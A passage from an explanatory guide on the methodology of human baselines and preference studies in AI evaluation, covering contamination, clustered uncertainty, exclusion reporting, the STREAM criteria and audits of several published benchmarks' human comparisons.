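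The worst case is usually far too pessimistic, since careless people rarely all choose the same model. A researcher with some evidence about *b* can use the less demanding condition *c* < (*q* − 0.5)/(*b* − 0.5). If the bad responses pick A at most 65% of the time, roughly the lean among bogus respondents in Pew's 2024 survey, a 56% result still holds with contamination below 40%. The worst case is appropriate when someone might be trying to promote a model.

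Huang and colleagues' deletion method is a comparable stress test for a whole leaderboard, and they encourage people to run it before publishing results. Analysing about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop. The method can miss changes in the ranking, so finding none doesn't prove that the ranking is stable.

### Uncertainty by participant

The usual margin of error assumes that votes are independent. But a participant who likes short answers will like them in vote after vote, so 50 votes from one person contain less information than one vote from each of 50 people. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about questions from one user.

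Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information is lost when votes by the same person are correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, gives it as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. Suppose 200 people cast 50 votes each and ρ is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 49, or 3.45, so the 10,000 votes carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The margin of error grows from ±1.0 point to ±1.8. If A's win rate is 51.5%, its lead would look real if the votes were treated as independent, but it is within the corrected margin of error.

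A simple way to allow for this is to resample people instead of votes. The researcher draws 200 participants at random from the 200 in the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all the votes of each person drawn. The researcher then refits the ranking to this new dataset and repeats the process a thousand times or more to see how much each score varies. The method needs enough people. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters (here, participants) for standard corrections, and warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of 8–12%. Liu and colleagues' data has 42 participants left, which is below that minimum regardless of how many votes they cast.

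Votes on the same prompt can also be related, since one model may be much better at answering it. Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, use resampling that models individual raters as well as items. They note that most evaluations collect only three to five ratings per item and lack an ID that links each rater's ratings across items. Without such an ID, researchers can't later calculate uncertainty by participant. The ID can be a random code, so they don't need to store names.

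### Results before and after exclusion

Researchers should report results for all participants, under the exclusion rule they wrote in advance, and preferably under a stricter rule as well. In an experiment, the main analysis should compare everyone assigned to each condition, and analyses that exclude people based on checks made after assignment should only be secondary.

The size of the change helps to show who was removed. Suppose A wins 56% of all votes, and the rule removes 10% of them. If the removed votes were cast at random, A's win rate should rise only to about 56.7%. If it rises to 62%, only 2% of the removed votes went to A, which random clicking can't explain. Those votes might have come from a group promoting B, or from sincere participants whom A served badly. The researcher needs to read some of their conversations before deciding which result to believe.

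## Reporting a study and judging someone else's

Readers can compare results before and after exclusion only if a paper reports both. Many papers omit even more basic facts, such as where the participants came from.

### What published studies leave out

For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from six computational linguistics conferences held in 2024 and 2025. All the papers had people judge medium-length or long texts written by a model. The researchers recorded whether each paper gave any information on 20 points that matter for repeating or interpreting the study.

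| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of participants | 77% |
| Agreement between participants | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical metrics | 9% |
| Attention checks or other data filtering | 6% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

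The median paper covered seven of the 20 points, and only five papers covered more than 13. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to cover 15 or 16, since a few points don't apply to every design. They gave credit for any information on a point, however vague.

These figures aren't specific to paid crowds. The most common number of participants was three, and participants were often students, experts or the papers' authors. A professor who asks two PhD students to rate summaries has no recruitment platform to name, and the researchers didn't distinguish details that didn't apply from details that were missing. Reporting seems to be better in fields that routinely pay participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 studies of how people make decisions with AI and found only eight that didn't mention incentives.

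Poor reporting also affects research that uses no human participants, because developers validate LLM judges against earlier human judgments. About half of the 284 papers used an LLM judge, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among those that used people to validate the judge.

Human baselines have similar problems. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of them using a checklist. They based it on a framework, built from research on measurement and AI evaluation, that covers how a baseline is designed, carried out and reported. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-authored, lists the faults as small or convenience samples, tests that differ between people and models, and results with no measure of uncertainty. Better reporting would fix only the last of these, but it would at least let readers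 see the other two.

### What STREAM requires of a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to model reports, also called system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model and its test results. It covers tests of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of its 28 criteria, three of which concern human baselines.

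| Subject | Half a point | A full point also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many there were and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Results | A suitable summary, such as the average score | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available, such as internet access | What motivated participants, how long a typical question took them, and any problems, such as poor effort |

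A developer that describes its participants as experts has to name their field and give their education or professional experience, because a virologist may know little about how to disperse a chemical. Differences between the participants' test and the AI's also matter, because developers often shorten the test for people to save money or let each expert answer only questions in their own field. If the experts skipped the hardest third of the questions and the model didn't, the two scores aren't comparable.

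The model report itself has to include all of this information, even if the test's creators have published it elsewhere. A developer with no human baseline can still earn full marks by explaining why one was infeasible or uninformative and offering another comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. If some details would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and include its statement.

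STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a weak human baseline, such as one based on just three postgraduates, by describing it honestly. The three criteria also don't require developers to report how many people they excluded or which checks they used to exclude them. Readers need this information when the participants come from a paid crowd.

### A checklist for readers

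The following checklist combines points from these sources with the safeguards discussed in earlier sections. It works for both preference studies and human baselines.

| Question | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| Who took part? | Number, source, country, and any expertise or experience with AI |
| What were they paid? | The hourly rate, and what any bonus rewarded |
| What tools could they use? | The rules on search engines and AI, and what the AI system itself could use |
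| Which checks did the researchers use? | The type of check, the pass mark, and whether it came before or after the main task |
| How many people did they remove, and why? | A count for each reason, starting from everyone who began |
| Does the result survive other exclusions? | The result for everyone, and under a stricter rule |
| What does the human score represent? | An average, a majority vote or the best attempt, with its uncertainty |

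A study should report how many people it excluded for each reason, so that readers can account for everyone recruited. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) recruited 344 people through Prolific at $12 an hour and kept 200. Of the other 144, 107 failed the quality checks, 17 had tried to take more than one of the related studies, and 20 were beyond the planned number. The checks tracked mouse movements and whether people left the window. Readers can tell from these counts that the checks removed 31% of the people recruited, so it would be worth seeing the result under a looser rule.

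Exclusions at screening are easy to leave out of a report. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, the study of social media posts, screening flagged 38% of the people who started. If the paper had reported only later exclusions, its crowd would have looked much more reliable.

Researchers should report their own mistakes in the same way. *Hey, guess what* (2026), which collected people's judgments of how typical various events are, reports that a processing error overwrote two participants' data and that the researchers recruited two replacements. It also reports that nine people failed the attention checks but eight of them had already received automatic approval, so anyone who saw only the approvals would have counted one failure.

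The last question on the checklist can matter more than all the others. An online study gave 1,729 crowdworkers puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. According to the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, they averaged 64% on the public evaluation set, but 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten people assigned to them. An AI system that scored 80% would be well above the average participant and well below the group's combined result. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a headline about "human performance" could refer to either.

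### Auditing the complementarity study

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested whether people and GPT-5-mini could do better together than GPT-5-mini alone. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, reading comprehension, fact-finding and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The main comparison used the 952 questions that remained after the researchers set some aside.

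| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual participants | 43.5% |
| Majority vote of participants | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, most common of 20 answers | 68.9% |
| Best combination of people and AI | 69.3% |

The study does well on the first two questions on the checklist. The 424 participants, Prolific's pre-qualified "fact checkers", spoke fluent English, used a desktop or laptop, and had approval ratings of at least 80%. They earned £15 an hour and averaged 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question, which isn't long for graduate-level science.

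The effect of the rule on tools is harder to interpret. Participants could search the internet and use AI, but they couldn't rely on AI alone. The account of the data collection doesn't include how many used AI or which models they chose. Their average of 43.5% could come from people who hardly used AI, or from people who would score 35% unaided but took a quarter of their answers from a model that scores 69%. GPT-5-mini seems to have answered from memory, so it didn't have the same tools as the participants.

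The attention checks were three simple questions mixed in with the others, and the researchers excluded participants who "failed to pass 1 out of 3". This could mean that they excluded anyone who failed at least one check, or only those who failed all three. If each check had four options, someone clicking at random would avoid exclusion about 2% of the time under the first rule and about 58% of the time under the second. Four exclusions would therefore be reassuring only under the first rule.

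Even so, the main comparison would hold under any plausible exclusions. The four excluded people supplied about 1% of the answers, so restoring them would barely change the results. The remaining participants would match GPT-5-mini's 68.9% only if about 37% of the individual answers were careless and all of those were wrong. Undisclosed copying from AI doesn't threaten the comparison either, because it would probably have raised the human score.

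The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-5-mini outscored experienced crowdworkers with internet access on this set of questions, but not a general claim that the model is 19 points better than people. One criterion for choosing sources was evidence that AI substantially outperforms laypeople on many of the questions, so the researchers partly selected for the gap. The crowdworker baseline also doesn't represent experts, as the researchers acknowledge, or people working unaided.

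Results for individual subjects need more care. On the graduate-level science questions, the correct answer was always the first option. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, but a participant who always clicked the first option would have scored 100%. People beat the AI on only one subject, conversations in which an assistant might have a hidden agenda, with 50 correct answers out of 60 (83.3%) to the AI's 49 (81.7%).

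The study also can't establish whether combining people with AI helps. The best combination beat the AI alone by 0.4 points, or about four questions. Unlike any of the 284 papers Mei and colleagues read, this study used a power analysis, which showed that it needed 1,500 questions to detect the benefit an earlier study had found. But the researchers dropped 300 questions that were too easy for the AI and used 40% of the rest to tune their method, which left 952. They estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting the gain they observed.

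### When "human" doesn't mean average

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduced AutumnBench, in which people and AI systems explore small simulated worlds and then take a test on them. The researchers recruited 517 English speakers through Prolific and screened out people who were colour-blind or failed attention and comprehension checks. Each person tried five problems, and each problem had 20 attempts in total.

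The answers to the first and fourth questions on the checklist are reasonable, but the answer to the last shows a weakness. The scores still varied widely after the screening, which the researchers attributed largely to differences in effort. For each problem they therefore took the 80th percentile of the 20 scores, which about four fifths of the attempts didn't exceed. They combined these values into a single "human" score, meant to represent "the average engaged human".

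The 80th percentile is the middle of the top 40% of attempts. It represents the typical engaged participant only if the other 60%, all from people who had already passed the checks, were disengaged and scored lower. If only 10% were disengaged, and those had the lowest scores, the median engaged attempt would be at the 55th percentile.

Taking the percentile separately for each problem raises the score further. Suppose 20 people try each problem, and five solve it while the other 15 score zero. The average score is 25%, but the 80th percentile is a full score on every problem, so the "human" score is 100% even if no participant did that well.

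AutumnBench's human score is therefore a high bar. Beating it is impressive, but a model that falls short may still be better than most of the participants. The researchers disclosed their choice of percentile, so readers can correct for it. Reporting the average and median too would help, as would applying the same percentile to repeated attempts by each model.

*TasteVal* (2026), a more recent benchmark of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, sets a similar kind of bar using experts. It paid 24 researchers, who had recently worked at organisations such as Google DeepMind and Oxford, to read about the field for four to 16 hours before starting. People and AI systems then had the same computing power, time and AI model for writing code, but people could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. These conditions are much better matched than those of the complementarity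 study.

At least two experts tried each task, and the baseline is the best attempt. The better of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at the 67th percentile of experts, and the best of three is at the 75th, so the baseline is somewhat higher on tasks that more people tried. A system that matches the baseline has therefore done better than a typical expert from this group.

### What a small team can afford

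Most of the checklist only requires the team to write down what it already knows. Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph for this, based on their own study. The paragraph is a good length, but it gives the annotators' agreement on yes/no questions as 73%, while the methods section gives 81%. Copying such numbers from the final analysis is safer than writing them from memory.

A preference study could report the essentials like this:

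> We recruited 430 US adults through Prolific and paid them £2.50 for a 15-minute task (£10 an hour). We asked them not to use AI, except for translation. Before the first comparison, 18 people failed both attention checks and did not continue. Another 12 left before finishing. The remaining 400 each compared ten pairs of replies, in random order and without model names. Model A won 56.0% of votes (95% confidence interval 54.1–57.9%, from resampling participants). When we applied a stricter rule, written in advance, and removed 20 people who had repeatedly copied both replies and left the page, Model A won 56.2%.

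Paying participants for such a study costs about £1,000, plus the platform's fee. Writing the exclusion rule in advance and running the analysis twice add a few hours of work. A team that can't afford more should still take both steps and limit its claim to the people it recruited.

Larger or more specialised samples soon become expensive. At £15 an hour, the complementarity study's 424 participants would have earned about £5,700 for the baseline alone. Experts cost far more. In an example of good reporting from STREAM, 15 biologists receive $200 an hour for a test of up to eight hours, which could cost $24,000 before bonuses. Their average score is 62%, with a confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Halving that interval would take about 60 experts and up to $96,000.

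It therefore makes sense to save the most expensive studies for the most important decisions. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that evaluators should test how well people perform with AI, instead of only comparing people against AI. Because this is slow and expensive, they suggest three tiers of testing. Automatic tests would screen every version of a model, AI stand-ins for people would help developers try out designs, and real participants would test systems close to release. They warn that the stand-ins probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, so the stand-ins shouldn't replace people in the final tier.

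A claim that a system is "better than humans" needs to be checked against every row of the checklist, because an error in any row can create or remove the system's lead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. Few crowdsourced baselines meet this standard. The rest can still support a narrower claim, such as "better than 420 experienced crowdworkers with internet access".

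The claim also needs enough human participants. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, tested five. Its best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but it also reports with 95% confidence that GPT-5 is at the 86th percentile or higher. Reporting this uncertainty is good practice. Even the lower figure probably depends on an assumption about how human scores are distributed, because five scores alone can't distinguish the 86th percentile from the 98th. Without such an assumption, if a model beat all five people, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it was above the 55th percentile.

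The claim that a model is "safe enough to release" needs even stronger evidence when it depends on the model scoring below people. STREAM requires developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one of its examples, a score below the 60% achieved by novices is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. If some of the novices had secretly used AI, that 60% would be too high, and a model that was better than unaided novices could score below it.

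Secret AI use is the more dangerous error here, because careless answers would only make the developer more cautious than necessary. A developer who relies on such a baseline should supervise the participants, or at least a random subset of them, and publish the results with and without those suspected of using AI. A preference study can't replace this comparison, because people comparing chatbots rarely ask for help with a weapon.
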